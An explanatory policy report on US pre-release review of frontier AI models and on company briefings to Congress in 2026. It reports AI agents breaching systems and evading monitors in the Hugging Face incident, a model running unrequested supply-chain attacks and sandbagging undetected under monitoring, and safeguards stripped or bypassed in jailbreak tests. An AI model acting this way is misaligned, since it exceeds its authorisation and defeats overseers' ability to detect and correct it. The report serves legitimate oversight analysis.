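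The centre's resources are easier to judge. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the centre's whole $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation comes to about $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The NSA can spend far more, so a review under the order may be better staffed than these figures suggest. But outsiders can't check that. They also can't check the time spent, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum.

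### Whether anything changed

Most public records of what reviews have changed come from the companies. OpenAI described how it fixed the flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic described the filter it added to bring Fable back. These accounts are useful, but a company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed quickly than one it decided not to fix. There is no public record for reviews under the August framework.

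The senators also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model, including informally and under the implied threat of export controls, and how the government records those instructions. Without a written record, nobody can later tell whether a restriction was the company's idea or the government's, and a court would have trouble deciding whether officials had acted lawfully.

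A review that leads to no changes may still have been sound, because the model may not have needed any. A record of many reviews is better evidence. If one model in three needed a fix that a competent reviewer would find, ten reviews in a row would lead to no fixes by chance less than 2% of the time. Such a record would suggest that reviewers were missing problems or that developers were ignoring their findings.

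### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's new task force could fill some of these gaps. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. It has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

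Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as another member.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it then had 120 days to report, so the report should be due around February 12, 2027. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but it is unclear whether the public will see it.

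At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to do a separate study of risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". The last topic could lead officials to look beyond the hacking skills that the June order covers. According to the White House, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

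No statute gives the Force authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can't order a developer to submit a model or delay a launch. But its members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Hegseth's department decides which AI products the military buys. Companies may therefore take a warning from the Force seriously.

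The task force's leaders have talked mainly about incidents. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. Clayton cited agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website while Anthropic was testing them between May and August. He said the public wants to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Incident reporting would help reviewers choose better tests, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

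In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the task force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. Such checks would need skilled testers, and the Commerce Department's centre is too small to do much more than it already does.

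The Force's membership also raises doubts about independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter, which brings discretion and secrecy. He worries that this focus will overshadow privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Sacks, whose objections reportedly delayed the June order, also serves on Trump's technology advisory council, which appears to be writing the risk study.

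Representative Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Congressional Democrats may soon be able to press these questions harder. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the party's newly elected majorities will investigate what AI companies have been doing for the past two years, and committees can subpoena documents that members can otherwise only request by letter.

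The Justice Department task force in that article's title, announced on November 5, will work with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign governments, organised criminals and fraudsters. The announcement gave it no role in testing models before release.

### What could be published safely

UK AISI's reports show that a government tester can publish useful results without giving instructions for an attack. Its report on Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts, the token limit and the defences missing from the simulated network. These details let readers judge how much the result meant, but would be little help to someone trying to break into a real company.

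American officials could divide up their own information in a similar way:

| Subject | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The steps, the deadlines, who decides and how a developer can object | Protected government networks and procedures |
| Threshold | The kinds of skill tested, and a simple screen that tells developers whether to expect a review | Test tasks, answers and exact scoring |
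| Participation | The model's name and the dates of the review, once the model is on sale | Unreleased products and launch plans |
| Results | Whether the model passed the threshold, how many runs it had and the main limits of the tests | Working attack code and flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Changes | What the developer fixed or restricted, and whether a second test confirmed it | Details that would help someone get around the fix |

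For most models the public part might fill two pages. For example, officials could report that they tested a near-final version for 24 days, with safeguards on and off, and that it exceeded the hacking threshold. They could then report that the developer added a filter, which held up in a second round of tests. The public part should also list what the reviewers didn't test, such as biology, so that nobody mistakes a hacking review for a general one.

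Even a summary carries some risk. If officials published exact scores for every model, hostile governments would know which one was most worth stealing, and developers might aim for scores just below the threshold. Saying only whether a model was above or below the threshold would reduce both problems. Officials could also wait to describe a flaw until the affected companies had fixed it, as security researchers usually do.

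Redaction is also a problem because the people who decide what to remove may be the ones the findings embarrass. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the evaluators publicly challenge a redaction. Government testers can't discuss classified findings in public, so they would need a similar safeguard. The senators proposed an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which would let members and cleared staff of the intelligence committees compare the two versions and object if the public one was misleading.

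## How companies have briefed Congress before launches

The results of reviews under the June order are secret, so members of Congress have had to learn about new models in other ways, including private briefings from the companies that build them. Some of these briefings happen before a model goes on general sale.

### The forms a briefing takes

On June 4, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a public hearing on frontier AI. A week earlier, the committee had named the witnesses and said it would livestream the hearing (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Frontier AI*, 2026). Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

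A briefing usually leaves no public record like this. Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath, but a lie is hard to prove without a transcript. Briefings take several forms:

- In a classified staff session, a company talks to committee aides who hold security clearances. They can discuss secrets such as foreign hacking methods, but the aides can't repeat them in public.
- In a private meeting, an executive talks to one or a few members. Outsiders know only what the participants choose to tell reporters.
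- In a roundtable, members hold a discussion with several outsiders at once.
- In a demonstration, members watch a model at work or use it themselves.

Some roundtables are open to reporters. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes one that a House Oversight subcommittee held in spring 2026 with AI executives and academics. Members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI's energy use, and whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". One asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. A discussion this broad introduces members to the subject but leaves little time to examine any particular model.

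No general federal law appears to require a developer to brief Congress before a launch. By September 2026 Congress had discussed AI for three years without passing a law on it, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Intelligence agencies are legally required to keep the intelligence committees informed of their own activities, but this duty doesn't extend to AI companies. A committee can subpoena a company, but this is slow and confrontational, and the committee must first know there is something to ask about. A developer can therefore usually decide whether and when to brief Congress, and what to show.

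### Sessions before 2026

Government officials gave the Senate's first classified briefing on AI for all its members in July 2023. It was the last of three educational briefings that summer, according to the Senate AI Working Group. The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* reported that the speakers included the Director of National Intelligence and the Deputy Secretary of Defense. They discussed the risks and opportunities of AI in general. Later that year the Senate held its AI Insight Forums, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept, according to The Next Web.

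The New York Times reported that OpenAI showed deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to lawmakers and officials in Washington a few days before launching it on February 2, 2025.

The table lists the best-documented sessions of 2026. Companies gave only three of them.

| Date in 2026 | Presenter | Audience | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Homeland Security researchers | House members and staff | Closed demonstration | Models without safeguards |
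| April 23 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Classified briefings | New models with strong hacking skills |
| Unknown, before June 26 | Anthropic | Representative Andrew Garbarino, possibly with others | Closed demonstration | Mythos attacking and repairing a bank's system |
| July 29 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Several senators | Private meetings | OpenAI's next model |
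| September 16 | Geoffrey Hinton and other outside experts | Members of Congress | Private briefing | The dangers of AI |

### Two April sessions that are easy to confuse

At the April 22 demonstration, NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security research centre on terrorism and technology, let House members and staff try American and foreign models with their safeguards removed. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article republished by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes how NCITE's researchers had asked an ordinary model and an "abliterated" one, whose refusal mechanism had been disabled, to plan an attack on Washington's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, but the other gave step-by-step instructions. Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer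 in under three seconds.

No developer presented this session, and it didn't preview a coming product. The organisers concealed the models' names, and Representative Andy Ogles said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf". Disabling a model's refusals in this way generally requires its weights, so at least some of the models were probably open-weight, the kind that the August framework exempts. The session showed members how easily a user can get a harmful answer once the safeguards are gone. It didn't show how much the answers would help a real attacker, because a frightening kidnapping plan may contain only information that a web search would find.

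The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide said the companies covered recent developments in frontier models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also discussed a White House memo, dated the same day, that accused China of "industrial-scale" copying of American models.

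The aide's description does not name any models. The committee later confirmed that it had been briefed on Mythos Preview, but did not say when. The OpenAI session probably covered GPT-5.4-Cyber, because Axios presented it as one of the new models at issue. There is no public record of what the companies told the staff about either model's abilities.

Because the sessions were classified, they probably drew on some government information, perhaps about foreign hackers or about official tests of the models. Only information that the government owns, produces or controls can be classified, so a company can't classify facts about its own product.

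The briefings also came after the companies had made their main release decisions. Anthropic had already announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The staff learned about the models before most people could use them, but too late to have much say in the launches.

These were probably only a small share of the briefings. OpenAI told Axios it had held several with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

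### What gets lost in the retelling

Garbarino gave the fullest public account of a company demonstration. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes him telling Punchbowl News that Anthropic asked Mythos to look for a flaw in a bank's systems and drain the accounts, "and then it went and did it". The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports that the model then found and fixed the same flaw.

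The bank was almost certainly a simulation, but neither account says so, nor does either say what defences the bank had, how much help the model received, or how many attempts it needed. Mythos Preview had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in only 3 of 10 attempts, so someone who watched a single attempt would have formed a very different impression depending on whether it succeeded.

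Raw Story also wrote that Anthropic had demonstrated "far more nefarious uses", and gave a kidnapping plan as its example. But Punchbowl had attributed the plan to an "unspecified model", and Garbarino had described asking for such a plan at the April 22 demonstration. Raw Story probably merged the two sessions, making it appear that Anthropic had shown Congress its own model producing a plan to kidnap a lawmaker.

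At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

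Finding a flaw in a computer system is much easier than using it to break in, reach sensitive data and leave undetected. Warner may have known more than the official was willing to confirm, or he may have summarized a careful briefing in one alarming sentence. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public can't tell which. Either way, Warner's remark shows that members of Congress learn about models from agencies as well as from developers, and that agencies can tell them about tests a company hasn't discussed in public.

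### Altman's meetings in July

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said on July 21 that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). The briefings would cover a new family of models, including how they would affect work. Lehane promised "really interesting capabilities", particularly for "work and scaling work".

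When Altman visited the Capitol on July 29, reporters mostly wanted to hear about the Hugging Face breach. He met Senators Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, both Ohio Republicans, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. He was also due to see Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Altman said he had discussed the breach with senators "a little bit" but that it wasn't the focus of the meetings, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems, he replied, "I mean there could be, yeah," according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

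Altman said he and the lawmakers had discussed OpenAI's new model and how to keep the country "excited about AI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He would not tell reporters what the model could do. Judging by the timing, it was probably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing 36 days later. The press accounts describe the meetings as private or closed-door, but not as classified.

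When reporters asked when or whether OpenAI would release the model, Altman said, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." If he meant it, these meetings came early enough for Washington to influence the launch, unlike the April briefings. But the senators could only ask questions and apply pressure. The officials with real influence worked for the administration, which was finishing its review framework that week.

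More is known about what Altman planned to show the White House. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios report that he would present a model able to do original scientific research and coordinate teams of AI agents, discuss its tendency to get around its own safeguards, and push for speedy approval. The senators may have heard a similar pitch, but the public accounts of their meetings give too little detail to confirm this.

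Altman also knew things about the government's plans that some senators apparently didn't. He had already seen the proposed review framework, The Free Press Journal reported, citing CNBC. OpenAI, which the framework would cover, was among the companies that suggested edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026). Warner, a senior member of the Intelligence Committee, was one of five senators who asked in an August letter how officials decide to restrict models.

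### Hinton and the outside experts

Senator Bernie Sanders invited no company speakers to the September 16 briefing. He planned an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, The Next Web reported. Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

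Most of what the public knows about the session comes from Hinton's comments to reporters. He thought Congress had about a year to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He called the breach a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. He wanted a law requiring off switches in advanced models, as Fourlis (2026) reported in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. Senator Rand Paul objected that this could harm innovation. Sanders had billed the session as bipartisan, but only one Republican senator attended.

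Hinton's one-year deadline is best treated as an expert's personal judgement. He supported it by pointing out that many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years instead of several decades. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish a one-year deadline for Congress, because the deadline also depends on how long a law takes to have any effect and how far ahead of such systems the law needs to be in place.

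The advantage of this panel was that none of its three members had a model to launch, and they could raise facts that a company might prefer to leave out. For example, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that two outside researchers found this by searching the internet after every monitoring system had missed it. It is unknown whether Cotra told the senators about this.

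The panel was independent of the companies, but it wasn't neutral. Semafor reported that Sanders was about to introduce a bill to pause AI development, and he invited two speakers who had long argued for more caution. A senator who attended only this session would have heard a stronger case for slowing down than for any alternative, just as one who met only Altman would have heard the case for a fast launch.

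### What lawmakers did afterwards

The April sessions have the clearest link to later action in Congress. Members told Axios that the demonstration of models without safeguards had made regulating AI feel more urgent to them. The committee said its June 4 hearing followed roundtables, a demonstration and briefings, including the one on Mythos Preview. At the hearing, Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how CISA turns early access to models into practical guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure.

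After private sessions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the committee held a public hearing at which neither company testified. The witnesses came from Google, the security company Corridor, the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. In July, members of the committee also took part in a war game on AI-enabled attacks against infrastructure, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

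It's harder to link the July meetings to any result. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act shortly before Altman's meetings on July 29. The bill, which would let the government step in when a company loses control of a model, came within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reported that Sanders said after the Hinton session that he sensed growing urgency among members. The House then left for its midterm recess, and AI regulation remained stalled in the Senate. On December 2, CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules because of the models' autonomous hacks during testing.

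Incidents seem to have influenced lawmakers more than company briefings did, which is unsurprising because a breach is public, has victims and leads constituents to ask questions. But this comparison may slightly understate the influence of briefings. Their main effect could be on the questions staff ask or the wording of a bill, which outsiders could rarely trace to a private conversation.

### Why both sides want them

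Garbarino told Axios that these sessions help his committee identify risks and make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions". He also told Punchbowl News that 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on. An hour with people who have spent months testing a model is a quick way for a committee with few technical staff to catch up. In a private session, members can also ask basic questions that they might be embarrassed to ask on television.

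Anthropic described its briefings as part of "ongoing engagement" on what its models can do and what this means for national security. Companies also have practical reasons to brief officials. An official who already understands a model is less likely to panic when it comes out, and the Fable shutdown showed how damaging a sudden government reaction can be. Lehane also wanted a process that would get leading models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries.

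These are good reasons to hold briefings, but they don't make the content reliable. The developer chooses which abilities to demonstrate and which failures to mention, and congressional staff without access to the model can't repeat its tests.

### The same visits served lobbying

OpenAI was open about its aims when Altman visited Washington in early June, the week Trump signed the order. Altman planned to ask Congress not to require government approval before a model's release, and to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He was due to meet House Speaker Mike Johnson, among others. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed new models.

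The request for testing money went partly against OpenAI's interests, because better-funded testers would find more flaws in its models. But together, the two requests would have given the government more knowledge of new models without the power to hold one back. In July, Altman told reporters that the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting.

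The July visit combined a product preview with lobbying. When Lehane announced it, he also called for a national AI standard and said that OpenAI would work with the states if Congress didn't create one. According to Infobae, OpenAI also asked that month for a stronger CAISI, independent audits and incident reporting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also in Washington, the week before Altman, to promote his own plan for an independent regulator.

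A demonstration can also work as advertising. If members watch a model empty a bank's accounts and then repair the flaw, they see both a serious danger and a product that banks and government agencies might want to buy. Anthropic had good reason to show both the attack and the repair, because Mythos can help attackers and defenders. But the developer of such a model sells access to it, and a lawmaker could easily leave thinking that the best protection is to make sure the right people have it.

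Federal lobbying reports wouldn't help the public tell these purposes apart. They list the issues a company raised and whether it contacted the House or the Senate, but they don't have to identify individual meetings or the members who attended.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticized private meetings that take the place of public testimony. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to testify at the June 11 hearing where Warner spoke about Mythos, but had a private dinner with Republican senators. Huang "can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public", Warren said in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

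Her complaint was about chip exports to China, but it applies equally to an executive who previews a model in private and avoids a hearing. Not every company that gives briefings avoids hearings. In December 2025, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, testified publicly before the House Homeland Security Committee.

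## What a useful congressional briefing contains

A company that wants to brief Congress before a launch needs members' time, so a committee has some power to set terms. It can decide who attends, what the company must send beforehand and who else speaks. A good procedure would have five steps.

### Preparing and running the session

The committee should first choose who attends. The chair and the senior minority member should both attend, along with someone from any other committee that already knows the subject. When House committees interviewed two Nvidia executives in December 2026 about chips reaching China, the Intelligence Committee was left out. Its top Democrat, Jim Himes, objected that regular intelligence briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to ask the questions (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Members of Congress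 can receive classified information because of their office, but their aides need security clearances. At least one cleared aide should be able to read an evaluation report critically.

The next step is to get documents, preferably a week ahead. They should include the draft system card, the full test results and the company's agreements with outside evaluators. Two requests to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach show how much preparation can vary. On July 31, the Republican chairman and top Democrat of a House subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), that described their concerns but listed no questions and set no deadline. On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats sent 23 detailed questions, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), and gave OpenAI two weeks to respond. The second letter was much better preparation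 because it left OpenAI less room to choose the subject. The first had more political weight because it came from both parties and from the subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity.

Companies have reason to be wary of sending documents to Congress. The Constitution generally protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in legislative proceedings, so a company whose secrets were disclosed there might have no remedy. Letting congressional staff read the most sensitive papers in a secure room, without keeping copies, would be a fair compromise.

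The committee should then hear the evaluators without the developer present, because separate interviews can reveal contradictions and omissions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to House members on a Tuesday, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to them the next day. Lawmakers said Teter contradicted Huang and told them about a job request from a suspected Chinese agent that Huang hadn't mentioned, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In a joint session, Teter might have followed Huang's account. AI evaluators are usually bound by confidentiality terms, so the committee should first ask the developer to release them from those terms in writing, and take note if it refuses.

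Someone should also write down every commitment, with a name, a date and a way to check it. Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* reports that at a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Pete Ricketts reminded Huang that he had "personally told members of this committee that chip smuggling was not an issue". A dated record of that assurance would have strengthened Ricketts's case.

The committee should meet the company again about a month after launch, and sooner if something goes wrong. Staff can then compare the promised safeguards with those in the released product and ask what has changed since the briefing.

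### Eight questions to ask

1. What can the model do that earlier models couldn't? The answer should include the number of attempts and the tasks it failed.
2. Which capability thresholds has it passed? The House Democrats asked OpenAI who had classified its models, on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place before testing began.
3. Who outside the company tested it, on which version, with what access and for how long? The company should also list any access it refused.
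4. What failed, including safeguards that testers broke and actions the model took without being asked?
5. What safeguards will protect the version that customers get, and who has tried to break them?
6. Who will have the model, and when? This includes employees already using it.
7. What result would stop or delay the launch, and who has the authority to act on it?
8. What does the company still not know?

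The House Democrats ended their own list with a version of the eighth question. Asking it takes no technical training, and if a company claims to have no uncertainty about a new frontier model, the committee has good reason to doubt its other answers. The seventh question is the hardest to answer well. The committee needs an answer it can check, such as "we would delay if outside testers found a universal jailbreak in under ten hours," rather than "we would never release an unsafe model."

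### A one-page note on GPT-6 Astra

A committee aide preparing for a session on GPT-6 Astra in early December 2026 could have written the note below using OpenAI's published accounts, evaluators' results, press reports and a senator's letter.

| Question | Public information | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities | Built a complete attack on a web browser; took full control of a hardened operating system; beat UK AISI's Zero Energy range in all 11 completed runs | None |
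| Thresholds | Critical for cyber risk, by OpenAI's own standard | **Not filled:** whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model |
| Testers, access and time | UK AISI tested it before release with its classifiers off; Irregular tested it too; Altman said OpenAI had submitted it for American review | **Not filled:** which American agencies tested it, with what access and for how many days |
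| Failures | Unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulated runs; could underperform undetected when told to evade monitoring | **Not filled:** what American reviewers found |
| Safeguards | Public version refuses advanced cyber tasks; OpenAI encrypts saved versions and monitors runs | **Not filled:** whether American officials asked for changes |
| Who gets it, and when | Some cybersecurity customers on September 3, other paying customers later; not the free tier or cheapest paid plan | **Not filled:** any trusted partners chosen with the government |
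| What would stop the launch | At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release | **Not filled:** the specific result that would have stopped this launch |
| Remaining unknowns | OpenAI called the model "less monitorable", according to a senator's letter | **Not filled:** how much harder it has become to investigate misbehaviour |

Only the first line is complete. Five of the seven gaps concern the American government's part in the launch, so a committee could ask the NSA or the Commerce Department to fill them even if OpenAI refused. It would need OpenAI to fill the other two. On launch day the note would have contained even less, because UK AISI announced the Zero Energy result almost three months later.

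The phrase in the last line comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal's September 9 letter to Altman (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), which asked how OpenAI had assessed "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra. In such designs, a model repeats some of its internal calculations before it produces a word, so more of its thinking may happen in numbers that nobody can read. Blumenthal relied on researchers' social-media posts, which are weak support for a technical claim. But OpenAI's own system card also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, so the question was a good one, and an aide could use it almost unchanged.

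### Ways to get and check information

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company has no legal duty to reply. OpenAI answered the House Democrats on August 31, a week late, and did not release the logs they had requested. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) listed nine groups of open questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. Anthropic received a similar request, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) judged that neither company had been as transparent as the office had asked.

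A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. House committees issue their own, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, wrote that only Speaker Mike Johnson could put AI chief executives under oath. The majority party controls the committees, so the 29 Democrats could not compel an answer. Their party takes control of both chambers, and of the subpoena power, on January 3, 2027.

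If a company defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee can also seek a court order. Either route can take months or longer, and few launches would be delayed that long, so threatening a subpoena may be more useful than enforcing one. At the December 3 hearing, the Banking Committee approved a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that would apply only if he failed to appear on December 17. A committee could do the same with a developer's test results by requesting them and approving a subpoena that would apply only if the developer didn't provide them.

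A hearing produces a transcript, and the committee can put witnesses under oath, as Hendrix recorded at the House hearing on AI security in June. A transcribed interview also produces a transcript, but it takes place in private and gives staff hours to pursue a single point. Representative Gregory Meeks argued that such an interview "should not replace a public hearing", which seems right, because voters and outside experts can't correct testimony they never hear. Committees that want the candour of a briefing should at least make it part of an authorised investigation or review, because the federal law against false statements covers unsworn lies to Congress only in certain settings, including that one.

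Whistleblowers can tell a committee which documents to request, but their legal protection is incomplete. Employees of publicly traded companies are protected from being fired for reporting suspected securities fraud to Congress, but a dangerous model doesn't necessarily involve fraud. Intelligence-agency staff, including those testing models at the NSA, can report an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees through an inspector general. Company contracts can discourage people from coming forward. According to Longterm Wiki, a senator asked Altman in August 2024 about non-disclosure agreements that allegedly stopped OpenAI's staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators. A committee should give employees a secure way to contact its staff and ask the company to confirm in writing that employees may use it.

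Congress can also require reports through an appropriations law. The law could require the Commerce Department to report on every pre-release test within 30 days, and could withhold some of the department's funds until it did. This would bind the department, not the developer, although agencies can put reporting terms in their contracts with companies. Withholding part of CAISI's $10 million would mostly hurt the testers, so it would be better to withhold money from the department's front office.

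Two of Congress's own agencies can help with checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, can examine how federal agencies run their reviews, and it sometimes tests products itself. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards and, in under 12 hours, got usable help from each with planning an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that GAO also acknowledged that many of the details were already on the internet, but found that AI had cut weeks or months of planning to hours.

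The audit began in December 2025, and the report became public on November 18, 2026. GAO is therefore too slow to help with a launch decision, but it could check months later whether the safeguards described in a briefing work. Congressional Research Service analysts can explain the law and help staff draft questions within days, but they can't test a model or compel a company to answer.

### What came of Hawley's inquiry

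In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, Axios reported. In his six-page letter, dated September 9, he also requested source code, internal communications, logs, and the agreements that governed the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

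Hawley's letter raised the right issues. He pointed out that the outside investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that they had looked mainly at July 7 to 13, though agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. He also accused OpenAI of knowing about the rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue. The investigators had not determined when OpenAI found out, so the answer would have to come from the company's records. Casar's September letter cited security alerts on June 27 and July 5, after which the evaluations continued. Those alerts support Hawley's accusation but don't show what senior staff knew.

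An OpenAI spokesperson replied publicly that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). That did not address Hawley's complaint, which was partly that OpenAI had redacted important details from the report. The same week, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). His request may have been more practical than Hawley's, because a Senate subcommittee would struggle to analyse source code and thousands of logs.

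Hawley held his hearing on September 30, the day before the answers were due, so senators may have had to question witnesses without those answers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that agents now work too fast for people to supervise in detail, and that companies rely on AI to monitor other AI. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, but it was unclear when he would introduce it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

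As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not answered the 16 questions and the subcommittee has not issued a subpoena. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) predicted that OpenAI probably wouldn't comply, and called the investigation a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. That description is a little harsh, since the inquiry put an independent evaluator on the public record and OpenAI may have replied in private. But Hawley loses his chairmanship in January, so the company has less reason to hurry.

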